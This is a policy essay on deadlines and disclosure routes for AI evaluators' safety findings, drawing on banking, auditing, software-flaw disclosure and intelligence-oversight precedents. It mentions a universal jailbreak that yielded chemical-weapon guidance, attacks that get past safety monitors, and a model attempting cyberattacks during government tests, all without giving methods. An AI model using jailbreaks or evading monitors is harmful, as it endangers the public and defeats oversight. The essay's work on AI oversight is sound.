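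Both repairs took few resources, and Anthropic had good reason to want them. A private warning is much weaker when the repair would take many resources or delay a release, because the company faces no consequences for waiting. When METR first described its exercise, Anthropic had patched only some of the vulnerabilities, and METR's account gives no deadline for addressing the others.

Companies do not always reply to warnings. In October 2025 Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the training programme MATS, emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets past a model's safeguards for many kinds of harmful request. He enclosed redacted evidence that the model had given step-by-step guidance on building a chemical weapon, but received only an automated response. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) suggests that fear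 of lawsuits may encourage such silence, since acknowledging a report creates a record that could later help to prove negligence. A remediation deadline gives companies a reason to respond by making silence risky too.

### How bank supervisors keep and publish findings

Bank supervision, Amodei's comparison for outside evaluators, relies on private warnings on a large scale. The main US federal supervisors are the Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC). Together with the credit union agency, they oversee more than 8,500 institutions, according to Morgan Lewis' *Banking Agencies Propose Major Changes to How Financial Institutions Are Rated* (2026).

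Examiners confidentially rate each bank from 1 (strong) to 5 (critically deficient) on capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk (CAMELS). They also give it an overall rating, which is not simply the average. Examiners also send the bank supervisory findings, which describe specific problems it has to correct. The Federal Reserve calls ordinary findings "matters requiring attention" and urgent ones "matters requiring immediate attention".

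If the bank's problems are more serious, the supervisor can draw up a memorandum of understanding, an informal agreement to fix them that also stays private. The last stage is formal agreements and orders, which the supervisor can enforce and which are normally public.

Until that last stage, the bank has to keep quiet as well. The FDIC and its fellow agencies have warned in an advisory that anyone who discloses ratings or other non-public supervisory information without permission may face criminal penalties. In 2005 the FDIC reminded banks that this applied to disclosures to insurers, some of which had been asking for the ratings before they would cover directors and officers against lawsuits. The Federal Reserve's rule, in the eCFR (the online code of federal regulations), also covers any information derived from confidential supervisory information, so a bank cannot avoid the rule by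 paraphrasing.

The banking rule prevents strong banks from advertising their ratings. This protects weak banks, because if every strong bank published its rating, customers would soon assume that any bank that didn't had a poor one. AI companies are under no such ban. A company can advertise a favourable review, while its evaluator is bound by contract to keep the findings confidential.

At the public stage, 12 U.S.C. 1818(u), as reproduced by the Federal Reserve, requires each agency to publish its final enforcement orders, and any later changes to them, every month. The agency must also publish any written agreement it could enforce, unless it decides that publication would be contrary to the public interest. That exception does not cover final orders. The agency may only delay publishing an order for "a reasonable time", and only after determining in writing that publication would seriously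 threaten the safety and soundness of an insured bank. Nothing in the subsection allows an agency to withhold information from Congress.

An AI evaluator could copy the power to delay into its contracts almost unchanged. That power requires a serious and specific harm, a written reason and a time limit, which is much more than most redaction rights require. But the statute only covers what happens after a supervisor issues an order. It sets no deadline for issuing one, so a bank can remain at the private stages for as long as its supervisor puts off the order.

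### Silicon Valley Bank

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023. It had taken large, mostly uninsured deposits from technology companies and put them into long-term securities, which lost value when interest rates rose. The Federal Reserve, its main federal supervisor, published a review of the failure that April. The review's *Executive Summary* blames the bank's board and managers first, but also says that supervisors did too little to make the bank fix the problems they had found. The bank and its parent company had 31 open supervisory findings when they failed, about three times as many as their peers.

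The Federal Reserve lists all 31 with their dates. Twelve were in the urgent category. The oldest, about technology risk, dated from June 2019, and fifteen had been open for more than a year. Six of the fifteen, which examiners had sent on 2 November 2021, were about managing liquidity, the bank's ability to find cash when depositors want it.

Supervisors eventually escalated in August 2022, when they downgraded the bank and began to prepare a memorandum of understanding. More than seven months later it was still a draft, and the bank failed before they delivered it. In 2021, staff had also told the bank to expect a memorandum about its information technology, but they dropped the matter because they felt policymakers would not pursue it. A bank has less reason to act quickly on a warning if its supervisor has dropped an earlier one.

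The staff interviewed for the review described pressure to reduce the burden on banks and gather more evidence before acting. They had come to feel that the burden of proof was on them, not the bank. Silicon Valley Bank was not unusual in this respect. The Federal Reserve's inspector general had noted that examiners at many troubled banks identified the main risks but decided on supervisory action too late to reverse the decline.

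The bank's published accounts showed the losses on its securities, but depositors could not have known that examiners considered its board and risk management ineffective, that it had repeatedly failed its own liquidity tests since July 2022, or that supervisors had identified liquidity as its greatest exposure in a recession in a December 2022 memo. The Federal Reserve released the confidential letters only after the bank failed, when it judged that the public interest outweighed the need for secrecy. Delivering the memorandum of understanding promptly would not have helped depositors directly, because informal agreements also stay private.

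Publishing the ratings might have made things worse. Until August 2022, supervisors rated the bank satisfactory on everything except liquidity, which they rated strong. They then downgraded liquidity, but only to satisfactory. Depositors who saw only those ratings would have worried less about liquidity, the weakness that later brought the bank down. The six findings of November 2021 described that weakness fairly well. AI evaluators therefore have a reason to publish specific unresolved problems alongside any overall verdict. METR's reviews of Anthropic, for example, included more than a verdict of low risk.

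American bank supervision has since narrowed. In August 2026 the OCC and the FDIC finalised rules that direct examiners to focus on material financial risks and limit how far back they look (Sanneh, 2026, *OCC and FDIC finalize narrower bank supervision procedures*). Neither agency was Silicon Valley Bank's main federal supervisor. But the Federal Reserve classed 20 of its 31 findings there as problems of governance and controls, and some findings of that kind may now be harder to justify.

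The same agencies have proposed relaxing the secrecy rules slightly. The OCC (2026) would let banks share confidential supervisory information without prior approval in more cases. The FDIC's proposal would also drop its permission requirement in certain cases, according to Morrison Foerster's *FDIC and OCC Propose Substantive Updates to Treatment of Non-public Information*. These changes may make business easier for banks, but they would not give depositors regular reports.

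### Whether an earlier warning would have caused the run

On 8 March 2023 Silicon Valley Bank announced that it had sold securities at a loss of $1.8 billion and needed new capital. Depositors withdrew more than $40 billion the next day, and managers expected them to withdraw over $100 billion more the day after, for a total of about 85% of the bank's deposits. Wachovia, a much larger bank that collapsed in 2008, lost about $10 billion in deposits over eight days. If the Federal Reserve had published its liquidity findings on Silicon Valley Bank in February 2023, the publication might well have started the same run a few weeks early.

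A warning in November 2021 would have been much safer. The bank had tripled in size in two years, interest rates were still close to zero and its securities had not yet lost much value. Worried depositors could have moved some of their money gradually, and managers would have had a strong reason to hold more cash. This is easier to see in hindsight, as the Federal Reserve (2023) cautions about its own review, which it completed in under seven weeks. Still, a warning seems to do the least damage while the institution can survive the reaction, although supervisors feel less need to give one then.

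*Stress Tests and Information Disclosure* (Itay Goldstein and Yaron Leitner, 2018) presents a theory of when such publication helps. A stress test estimates how much a bank would lose in a severe downturn. In the paper's model, a regulator knows how strong each bank is and decides what to tell investors. A bank survives if it can raise enough money by selling an asset, and investors who cannot tell the banks apart offer each one the average value of the banks' assets.

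For example, suppose ten banks each need to raise 100. Six have assets worth 130 and four have assets worth 60, so the average is 102. If the regulator says nothing, investors will pay 102 to any of them and all ten survive. If it publishes everything, the four weak banks fail.

Now suppose that a crisis reduces the stronger banks' assets from 130 to 110. The average falls to 90, so if the regulator discloses nothing, no bank can raise 100 and all ten fail. If it discloses everything, the six stronger banks survive. It can save seven by identifying three of the weak banks and passing the others as a group, since their average value is about 103. Including a second weak bank would bring the average below 100, and the whole group would fail.

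So when investors are confident, publication can destroy a bank that would otherwise have survived, but once confidence has gone, it may be the only way to save the sound banks. The example relies on the strong assumptions that banks know no more than investors about their own strength and that investors believe the regulator is following its announced rule. If banks knew more than investors, the best ones might refuse to sell at the average price.

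The American stress tests of 2009 resemble the crisis half of the example. On 7 May regulators published results for each of the 19 largest bank groups and told ten of them to raise a total of about $75 billion. Many investors had feared worse, and most of the ten soon raised the money privately. Peristiani, Morgan and Savino (2010), in *The Information Value of the Stress Test and Bank Opacity*, found that investors had largely worked out beforehand which banks would fall short, but not by how much. The Treasury had also promised to provide capital if private investors would not, so a bank could survive the news that it was weak, and regulators could be frank.

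The best argument for secrecy in banking is that disclosure can start a run, and a weak bank gets weaker as depositors leave. AI has no close equivalent, because a model with poor safeguards doesn't become more dangerous when customers abandon it. The main risk in publishing an AI evaluator's findings is an information hazard, which usually comes from describing the method of attack rather than from disclosing that a problem exists. The comparison with banks therefore doesn't justify giving AI companies the same blanket secrecy.

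### The twelve-month rule for auditors

American law gives audit firms a kind of deadline that bank supervision lacks. After the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 created the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB) to inspect the firms that audit listed companies. It inspects the largest firms every year and the others at least once every three years.

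Each inspection report has a public part and a part that starts out private. The public part describes faults in particular audits, without naming the clients. The private part criticises the firm's quality control, meaning how it trains, supervises and checks its own auditors. Under section 104(g)(2) of the Act, these criticisms stay private if the firm addresses them "to the satisfaction of the Board" within 12 months of the report's date. If it doesn't, the board publishes them.

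The firm chooses how to fix the problems and submits evidence of the fixes before the year is up. The board's staff assess the evidence, and the board decides whether it is good enough. A firm that disagrees can ask the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees the board, to review the decision before publication.

Under this rule, criticisms of an audit firm become public if the firm does nothing, whereas criticisms of a bank stay secret until its supervisor acts. The audit firm also has to prove that it has fixed the problem, while Silicon Valley Bank's supervisors felt that they had to prove the bank hadn't.

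The board first used this power against one of the four largest firms on 17 October 2011, when it published its criticisms of Deloitte. It was concerned that the firm's culture tolerated auditors who relied on what a client's managers told them without enough critical analysis. The criticisms came from a 2007 inspection and a report dated May 2008. The law keeps such criticisms confidential for one year, and it sets a deadline for the firm but none for the board's decision. The public waited nearly three and a half years to read them, and by then Deloitte could reply that its practices had changed.

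Publication does seem to hurt audit firms' business. *PCAOB Quality Control Inspection Reports and Auditor Reputation* (Nagy, 2014) found that firms lost market share after the board published its criticisms of their quality control. Most firms that have had such criticisms published are small, so the result may not fully apply to a firm like Deloitte.

Boone, Khurana and Raman (2015) studied an earlier public disciplinary order, issued against Deloitte in December 2007 over one of its audits. In the three years after the order, Deloitte did worse than its large rivals at keeping clients, winning new ones and raising fees. They detected no difference in audit quality between Deloitte and those rivals before or after the order. Neither study isolates the effect of the 2011 release. Together, the studies support the view that firms have reason to fear publication, but they offer much less evidence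 on whether that fear leads to better audits.

The twelve-month rule was unchanged at the start of 2026. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have abolished the PCAOB, the board that applies the rule, and given its duties to the SEC, but the provision was dropped in the Senate. Because the rule is in the statute, neither the board nor the SEC can repeal it without Congress.

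Twelve months would be too long for most AI findings. A company can release several models in that time, so an evaluator might still be arguing about the monitor for a model that nobody uses any more. A long deadline can also expire at a bad time. If the audit rule had applied to Silicon Valley Bank's liquidity findings of November 2021, the deadline would have fallen in November 2022, when depositors were already leaving. A six-month deadline would have fallen in May, before the bank began to fail its own liquidity tests. An AI evaluator could publish by default, as under the audit rule, but after a much shorter period, and it should also set a date for its own decision.

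### The British plan to name firms under investigation

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates financial firms in the United Kingdom, tried to publicise its investigations much earlier. It normally announces that it is investigating a named firm only in exceptional circumstances. In February 2024 it proposed to do so whenever an announcement would be in the public interest, arguing that earlier publicity would deter misconduct, reassure the public and encourage witnesses to come forward.

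Banks, trade bodies, ministers and a House of Lords committee objected. They feared that an announcement would damage a firm's share price and reputation long before it could clear its name, and many FCA investigations end without action. The original plan gave firms only one business day's notice. In November 2024 the FCA offered ten, and said it would consider the likely effect on the firm in its public interest test. It dropped the test in March 2025, citing the lack of consensus.

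It kept some less contentious changes, which let it confirm an investigation that is already public, warn consumers about suspected unlawful activity by unregulated firms, and describe what it is investigating without naming the firm.

The plan failed partly because it would have published suspicions. A firm under investigation has no finding to answer and no specific problem to fix, so it can't prevent the announcement by behaving well. Under the audit rule, the firm sees a reasoned criticism and has a year to deal with it before the criticism is published, which makes publication much easier to defend. AI evaluators should likewise finish an assessment before they threaten to publish it. The dispute also shows that a fixed date leaves less to argue about than an open-ended public interest test, which invites lobbying over every case.

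### Ninety days for software flaws

Security researchers have the most experience with short deadlines. Project Zero, a team at Google that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own, gives a product's maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the technical details. Under the policy it adopted in 2021, Project Zero waits another 30 days if the maker produces a fix in time, so that users can install it. A maker that needs slightly longer can ask for an extra 14 days.

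The limit is seven days if attackers are already using the flaw. Secrecy does little for users once criminals know the method, and a warning at least lets users disconnect a system or watch it closely. An AI evaluator could follow the same principle. The case for waiting is much weaker if it finds signs that someone is already exploiting a weakness, or that a company's agents have used it.

Project Zero's figures suggest that companies can work to such a deadline. Makers fixed about 93% of the 376 flaws it reported under the 90-day policy from 2019 to 2021. The average repair took 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 three years earlier. Software companies were also improving their security for other reasons, so the deadline may not explain all of the speedup.

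In July 2025 Project Zero began a trial in which it also publicly announces each flaw within a week of reporting it to the company. The notice names the company and the product and gives the date of the report and the date the 90 days end. Readers can see that a problem exists and whether the company is late, but the notice leaves out technical details, so it tells attackers very little. This could suit AI evaluators, since much of what a company might want to hide is the fact that someone has complained.

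AI companies have adopted little of this. Barton-Cooper and his co-author Adam Gleave, who runs FAR.AI, found that only OpenAI and Anthropic offered a concrete way to report jailbreaks. Both companies' programmes for jailbreaks involving chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons require a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic's agreement covers even flaws that the company has already resolved. FAR.AI tests models before release for many of the leading developers, but in Gleave's experience the companies dispute how serious a flaw is, set their own timetable for dealing with it and don't guarantee that they will act. Gleave finds and reports such flaws for a living, so he is not neutral, but the published terms support much of what he says.

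Anthropic's newer programme for jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks is much more open. Anyone can submit a report without signing a confidentiality agreement, publish it after coordinating the timing with Anthropic, and send it to other companies. Barton-Cooper and Gleave attribute the difference to outside pressure rather than the severity of the risk. Their reason is that Anthropic set up the programme after the American government had reportedly suspended access to Claude Fable 5 over its cyber capabilities. If they are right, companies can accept publication on a timetable when they have a reason to, and the stricter terms elsewhere are partly a choice.

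### Flaws that have no clean fix

A deadline for ordinary software assumes that the maker can fix the flaw and that everyone can tell when it has done so. Many AI flaws don't fit these assumptions. Google has declined to run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks, arguing that fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave disagree, and point to methods that can block a whole class of jailbreaks using a few examples. In September 2025, AISI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre considered how far software practice applies to AI safeguards.

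Both sides of that dispute may be partly right. A company can often block a known method within days, but the model may still comply with the same request when asked another way. No system AISI tested has resisted every jailbreak, so if "fixed" meant that no jailbreak worked, every deadline would end in publication and a company would gain nothing by hurrying.

A deadline should require something that the company can do by that date. For a jailbreak, that might mean blocking the reported method and close variations on it. If a monitor is unreliable, the company could withdraw some of its agents' permissions until it has a better monitor. If neither is possible, it can correct any public statement that claims the protection works. A company can nearly always do this, so it can seldom say truthfully that it had no way to respond.

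The two sides also need to agree on how they will measure whether a repair has worked. Suppose an attack gets past a monitor in eight attempts out of ten. The agreement might require that, after the repair, testers with a week to adapt the attack succeed in no more than one attempt in a hundred. Setting a figure in advance would prevent a later argument over whether a partial repair counts.

An embedded evaluator can check whether a repair works by testing it on the company's real systems, which Charnock and colleagues see as one advantage of working inside the company. They would also make a named senior employee formally accountable for reviewing the findings and overseeing the response, so that a warning like Barton-Cooper's could not get lost in a shared inbox.

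If the deadline passes without an adequate response, the evaluator should publish less than Project Zero does. Software users, or the security firms they employ, can often use full technical details to protect their own systems, but users of an AI model seldom can. The evaluator could instead publish the type of weakness, its severity, when it told the company and what the company has done since. By doing so, it would put pressure on the company and warn customers not to rely on the safeguard.

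Some jailbreaks work on models from several companies. An evaluator that warns only one company leaves the others exposed, but waiting for all of them lets the slowest decide when the public finds out. Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would notify every affected company and the relevant government bodies at once, with a single deadline. It would grade reports by a common standard, help researchers publish after the deadline, and release figures on how long each company took to fix the flaws. The CERT Coordination Center at Carnegie Mellon University has done similar work for software since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several American universities released FLARE-AI, a tool that sends reports of AI flaws into the center's process, but the tool depends on companies' willingness to take part.

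A deadline for repair makes little sense for models whose weights anyone can download. The developer can improve the next version, but it can't recall the copies that people already have. The evaluator should give any warning time to the people who might have to defend against misuse.

The evaluator must also be prepared to publish when the deadline passes. An extension is reasonable if the company can show that a repair is nearly ready, and Project Zero's 14 days are a sensible limit. After repeated extensions, the company would learn, as Silicon Valley Bank did in 2021, that a threatened step may never come. How believable the threat has to be depends on how much the repair would cost the company.

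A 90-day deadline is conventional, but for many AI findings the company's own plans are a better guide. If the company intends to give its agents wider permissions in six weeks, a 90-day deadline would fall after the decision the finding ought to influence. When the evaluator delivers the warning, it should ask for the company's release and deployment dates, and set the deadline before the next release or deployment that would make the problem worse.

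## Going to officials and legislators when secrecy blocks publication

A remediation deadline puts pressure on a company because the evaluator can publish when it expires. It does little when a government has classified the finding or told its own testers to keep quiet. A tester who publishes anyway risks dismissal, or prison if the material is classified. The tester's remaining option is to take the finding to officials or legislators who may lawfully hear it, preferably ones with some power to publish it themselves. This became a practical problem in the United States in the summer of 2026.

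### How the American testing centre went quiet

In April 2026 the White House removed Collin Burns, the new director of CAISSI (then called CAISI), four days into the job. In May the Commerce Department took down web pages about the centre's agreements with three companies. In June, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*, the administration stopped the centre from publishing its assessments of models. The *Wall Street Journal* broke that story on 9 June, relying on several unnamed people familiar with the matter, as Hsiao notes in *Trump administration reportedly halts public AI capability reports amid national security push* (2026).

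The halt was not complete. In July the centre and AISI published a joint preliminary assessment of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, which found that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks during the tests. But Ro Khanna (2026), the senior Democrat on the House committee on the Chinese Communist Party, complained in August that the centre had also stopped publishing findings on Chinese models' propaganda and censorship.

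Meanwhile the administration was classifying some of the testing. On 2 June President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, which provided for a voluntary review of frontier models before release. The order also required the Treasury and two security agencies to build a classified process for measuring how good models are at cyberattack. One of those agencies is the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and protects government networks. The NSA's director decides when developers and researchers may see the results, so a company might not learn what the government found about its own model.

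Ten days later, the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models, citing an undisclosed national security concern. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone within hours. The department lifted the last restrictions after 18 days of private negotiation. Officials later described the concern as a narrow jailbreak, according to a letter from five Democratic senators released by the Office of Senator Gillibrand (2026).

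Officials finished the framework for the voluntary review at the end of July and presented it to leading AI companies at the White House on 4 August. The companies agreed to it, but the administration did not plan to publish it, according to Fortune's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026). Outsiders did not know which models it covered, what thresholds it set, or which "trusted partners" would get early access to the most powerful systems.

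Members of both parties had begun to ask questions by then. Ted Budd, a Republican senator, wrote on 26 June to ask that the centre be free to publish "to the extent possible" (Office of Senator Budd, 2026). The five Democrats wrote on 3 August to ask about the standards and legal authority for restricting a model, and how a company could appeal. They requested an unclassified answer within 30 days, with a classified annex if necessary. Khanna asked the Commerce Secretary to justify, by 1 September, the reported block on the centre's assessments. Such letters put questions on the record but do not oblige anyone to answer.

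On 7 August, the non-profit group Protect Democracy asked four agencies for the framework under the Freedom of Information Act, which lets anyone request federal records, and on 1 September it sued to enforce the request. The first response came quickly and ran to 132 pages, but Marcus found in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* (2026) that officials had blanked out nearly all of it. Allen argues in *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (2026) that the executive branch was choosing which companies could release products, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or outside experts.

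The two sides then agreed on a narrower request, but on 30 October the government refused that too, as The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports. It withheld all 30 records it had found, a total of 60 pages, and said it could not separate out any part for release. After twelve weeks of requests and litigation, it had to supply only an index describing each record. The index, which Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises, shows that the framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government cited a draft executive order from May as the legal authority for the framework, and it is withholding that draft as well.

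By November the centre's independence was in doubt as well. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had recently asked the centre's staff to report informally to one of its offices. The centre also had no permanent director, according to the AP story, which ABC News carried as *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Some people think being closer to the president could bring the centre more prominence and money, but the new arrangement also means that a tester with an unwelcome finding would report it to an office with a political interest in whether anyone else hears it.

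### The case for silence

The government has some good reasons for secrecy. Hostile states can use a detailed account of what a model can do in a cyberattack to work out which model is worth stealing and which defences are out of date. Publishing the tests would let developers train their models to pass them. The names of trusted partners came from confidential customer lists, according to the government's index, and attackers could use a list of organisations with early access to a powerful model to choose targets. Budd, who wanted the centre to keep publishing, accepted that the NSA's expertise was needed and that adversaries might steal or sabotage American systems.

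Critics mostly concede this and object to how far the secrecy extends. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and the Center for Democracy and Technology led a letter to the president signed by 28 organisations, from the conservative Americans for Prosperity to the progressive Center for American Progress. The signatories accepted that officials might need to withhold parts of the framework, but wanted its standards, requirements and structure made public. They added that sharing it only with the largest companies puts smaller developers at a disadvantage. Aya Ibrahim, quoted in AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook*, objects that nobody outside can judge whether the government's benchmarks are any good. The five Democratic senators thought secrecy was also bad for security, because customers who can't predict when Washington will cut off an American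 model may switch to a Chinese one.

The critics are right that the rules should be public, though the government has good reason to keep many of the results secret. Knowing how long before release a company must submit a model, or how it can appeal, would not help anyone attack a power station. It is hard to believe that none of the seven pages could safely be released, particularly as the companies have already agreed to them. Even results can often be published in summary, as the July assessment of Kimi K3 was. But a government tester can't decide alone what to release, because other people hold the power to declassify.

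### Section 8 of Senate Resolution 400

Intelligence overseers have dealt with the same problem for fifty years. In 1976, after investigations had exposed assassination plots and domestic spying, the Senate passed Resolution 400 to create its Select Committee on Intelligence. Section 8 gives the committee a way to publish classified information even if the president objects. It works in stages:

1. Any member may ask for a vote on disclosure, and the committee must hold it within five days. The test is whether disclosure would serve the public interest.
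2. If the committee votes to disclose something that the executive branch wants kept secret, it notifies the president. Since 2004 it has had to notify and consult the Senate's two party leaders first.
3. The president has five days to object. He must do so personally and in writing, give reasons, and certify that the threat to the national interest outweighs any public interest in disclosure. If he doesn't, the committee may publish.
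4. If he objects, the committee may refer the question to the full Senate by majority vote, and the two leaders may do so jointly.
5. The Senate debates the matter in closed session and then votes in public, without revealing the information. It can approve disclosure in whole or in part, refuse it, or leave the final decision to the committee.

The Senate must finish its closed debate by the ninth day it sits after the committee reports the matter, so the whole procedure could take only about a month. Unusually, section 8 also lets the committee publish if the president does not respond, whereas in most secrecy disputes the person who wants to publish has to keep pressing for release.

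The full Senate has apparently never voted to publish a secret over a president's written objection. Committees prefer to negotiate because they will need the agencies' cooperation later, and senators in the president's party seldom want to defy him. The threat of such a vote may still have some influence, though it is hard to say how much.

The House of Representatives has a similar rule, and in its one famous use, the speed of release depended on whether the president liked what was being released. On 29 January 2018, the Republican majority on the House Intelligence Committee voted to release a memo accusing the FBI of misleading a surveillance court. President Trump liked the memo, and it was public four days later. The committee then voted unanimously to release the Democrats' reply, but Trump declined to clear it as written, and a redacted version came out only on 24 February. Neither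 memo went to a vote of the full House.

Section 8 covers only information held by the Intelligence Committee, so it would not reach every AI finding. Because that committee oversees the NSA, it would have a good claim to see the classified cyber benchmarks. NIST, the centre's parent agency, answers to the Senate Commerce Committee, which has no equivalent procedure. A tester with a classified finding might do better to make sure the Intelligence Committee has it too.

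An individual senator can also disclose secret information in a debate, because the Constitution protects members of Congress from prosecution for what they say there. In 1971 Senator Mike Gravel used this protection to read parts of the Pentagon Papers, a secret history of the Vietnam War, into the record of a subcommittee. But under Resolution 400, the Senate can still censure a senator who discloses the committee's secrets without a vote, remove them from the committee or expel them from the Senate.

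### The report on CIA detention

The Intelligence Committee's longest fight over publication concerned the CIA's secret prisons. In March 2009 the committee voted 14 to 1 to study how the agency had detained and interrogated terrorism suspects after the September 2001 attacks. Its staff reviewed more than six million pages of records. In December 2012 the committee voted 9 to 6 to approve a report of over 6,000 pages. The report concluded that the CIA's harsh interrogations were not an effective way to get intelligence, and that the agency had given the White House, Congress and the Justice Department inaccurate information about them.

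In April 2014 the committee voted 11 to 3 to seek the release of a summary of about 500 pages, rather than the whole report. It sent the summary to the executive branch for declassification instead of invoking section 8. The administration therefore made the first round of redactions, with advice from the CIA, the subject of the report. In August the committee got back a text with about 15% blacked out. The chair, Dianne Feinstein, objected that the redactions removed facts that supported the findings. In one dispute, the CIA wanted to remove the pseudonyms the committee had given its officers, because readers could use them to work out what each officer had done and perhaps who the officer was.

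The committee published the summary on 9 December 2014 with about 7% still blacked out, so four months of argument had restored roughly half of the missing text. The timing probably helped, because Republicans had won the Senate in November and would take over the committee in January, after which the report might never have appeared. Mark Udall, a committee member who had just lost his seat, had also not ruled out reading it aloud on the Senate floor. Officials warned that publication would provoke attacks on Americans abroad, and embassies tightened their security, but no wave of violence followed.

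The route took five years and nine months, including two years after the report was complete. It gave the public a detailed and mostly readable account, but the full report remains secret. In 2015 Congress limited interrogators across the government to methods in the Army's field manual, though President Obama had already banned the CIA's methods by executive order in January 2009. An evaluator with a finding about a model due for release next month could not wait this long, but the route could suit an inquiry into how a company or an agency behaved over several years.

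The dispute also shows why embedded evaluators should be careful about using their host's computers. The committee's staff had to read the records in a building provided by the CIA, on a computer network the CIA had set up. In July 2014 the agency's inspector general found that CIA employees had improperly accessed the part of the network reserved for the committee, and the CIA's director apologised. METR's embedded team likewise uses Anthropic's equipment. An overseer who is drafting criticism of its host, or considering whether to take a finding elsewhere, should use machines that the host does not control.

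### Senator Wyden's warning

Ron Wyden, another member of the committee, tried a faster route in 2011. Section 215 of the Patriot Act allowed the government to obtain business records relevant to a terrorism investigation, and Wyden knew that the government interpreted it in a way he thought the public would never guess from the text. The interpretation was classified, and most of the committee supported the programme that relied on it. On 26 May, as the Senate debated whether to extend the law, Wyden told his colleagues that when Americans learned of the interpretation "they will be stunned and they will be angry".

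The Senate voted to extend the law the same day, by 72 to 23. The warning prompted the *New York Times* and the American Civil Liberties Union to sue for documents about the interpretation, but in 2012 a judge let the government keep them secret. The public learned of the interpretation only in June 2013, when the *Guardian* published a court order leaked by Edward Snowden, an NSA contractor. The government had decided that almost everyone's telephone records were "relevant", and the NSA was collecting them in bulk. In 2015 a federal appeals court ruled that section 215 did not permit this, and Congress ended the bulk collection.

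Wyden needed nobody's permission and could speak on the day of the vote. He told the public which law to worry about and that the government was claiming more power than its wording suggested. But without an example, few people could tell whether the problem was serious or merely technical. His colleagues could have read the classified papers, and most still voted for the law. The warning gained much of its force two years later, when the leak showed he had been right.

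A government tester or a senator on the committee could give a similar warning about an AI system, for example that a safeguard the public relies on is much weaker than the company's description implies. METR's October hint about the examples Anthropic had withheld was similar, but it was part of a long published review, so readers had much more to judge it by. A warning without details works best when it identifies a decision that someone still has time to change and when others can check it in private, although Wyden's warning met both conditions and still failed.

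### The Russia report

In Britain, the head of government has more control over what the Intelligence and Security Committee publishes. The committee is made up of members of both Houses of Parliament, and under the Justice and Security Act 2013 it must send each report to the prime minister before Parliament sees it. The prime minister can require it to leave out anything that would harm the work of the intelligence agencies. The Act sets no deadline for this review and gives Parliament no vote to overrule the prime minister.

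On 17 October 2019 the committee sent Boris Johnson its report on the threat from Russia. The agencies had already reviewed the text and agreed the redactions. Dominic Grieve, who chaired the committee, expected clearance within about ten working days, in time for publication before a general election. Ministers replied that such reviews usually took longer. Parliament dissolved on 6 November with the report still unpublished. Johnson cleared it on 13 December, the day after he won the election. By then the committee no longer existed, and the government was slow to set up a new one. The new committee first met in July 2020 and published the report on 21 July.

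The delay lasted nine months, although the security review was largely complete at the start. The committee found in its report that the government had not properly tried to find out whether Russia had interfered in the 2016 referendum on leaving the European Union, which voters might have wanted to know before the election. The government rejected the committee's call for an assessment of the referendum, but in 2023 Parliament passed a new espionage law, which the committee had said was badly needed.

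Here an official with no clear security objection could hold up a report by doing nothing. Section 8 is better designed because the president has to object within five days and give his reasons. A statute for AI testers could likewise make a summary public on a fixed date unless a named minister objects in writing. It should also let the testers publish if an election or a vacancy leaves their overseers without a quorum.

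### Telling the person harmed

Sometimes an oversight body should tell a particular person about a finding even if the public can wait. Section 231 of Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 covers mistakes in official surveillance, such as a police force obtaining the wrong subscriber's internet records and searching an innocent person's home. The Investigatory Powers Commissioner, a senior judge who oversees surveillance, must tell the person affected if the error is serious and telling them is in the public interest.

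An error counts as serious only if it caused significant prejudice or harm to the person concerned. A breach of their human rights is not enough by itself. The Commissioner decides whether disclosure is in the public interest by weighing the seriousness of the error and its effect on the person against the damage that disclosure might do to national security, the fight against serious crime, the country's economic well-being or the work of the intelligence agencies. The body that made the error can argue its case but does not make the decision. If the Commissioner informs the person, he must also tell them about any right to bring a claim before a special tribunal and give them the details they need to use it. His annual report includes the number of people he has informed.

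A rule like Section 231 would suit AI incidents with identifiable victims. If a classified test led to a model breaking into a hospital's network, an independent judge could require the testers to tell the hospital which systems to check, while the rest of the test stayed secret. The threshold would need to be lower, though, because Section 231 applies to harm already done, and a hospital with an intruder in its network needs to know before the harm becomes significant.

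### Anthropic and the Commons committee

Parliaments also run into secrecy that no government has imposed. On 27 November 2026, Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted text of METR's report on the speed of the company's AI research, or for the missing material in another form. He also asked for the basis for each redaction (Faisal, 2026, *UK Parliament Demands Anthropic Hand Over Unredacted METR Safety Report*). The committee had been looking into AI safety that autumn and had invited four leading companies to give evidence in October. Its possible questions included whether safety testing before release should be compulsory (Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, 2026, *Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic invited to appear before Business Committee*).

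Anthropic refused on 4 December. Pip White (2026), its head of UK and Ireland, repeated the company's earlier defence that the redacted information was commercially sensitive and could help other developers. She agreed that METR's findings were serious and that the redactions made its work hard to verify. In her letter, she gave one general reason for all the redactions instead of explaining each one.

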